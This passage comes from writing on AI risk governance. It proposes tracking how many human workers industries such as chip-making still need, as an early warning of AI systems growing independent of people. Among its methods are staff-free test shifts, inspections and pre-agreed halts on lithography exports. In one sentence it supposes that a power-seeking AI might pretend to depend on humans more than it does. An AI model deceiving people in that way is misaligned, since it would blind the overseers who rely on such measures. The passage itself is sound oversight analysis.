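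Companies might not accurately report how much they still need people. A company that must employ people by law has a reason to call them essential, and one that wants to impress investors has a reason to call them unnecessary. An AI that wanted power might also try to look more dependent than it was. Practical tests would be harder to fake. A factory could send its staff home for one shift, then for three days, and record what failed first. Strikes and holidays might show some of the same things. Jacobstein suggests random inspections and insurance requirements for nanotechnology laboratories, and governments could use both to make factories carry out these tests.

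Testing one plant would not reveal its dependence on others. A chip factory might run for a week without staff and still need chemicals from a plant run by people. The count would also give no warning of an AI that was developing a completely different technology.

Governments would also need to agree in advance what to do if the number fell. For example, they might agree that if chip-making came to need fewer than 100,000 people, companies would have to stop delivering lithography machines until inspectors found out why.
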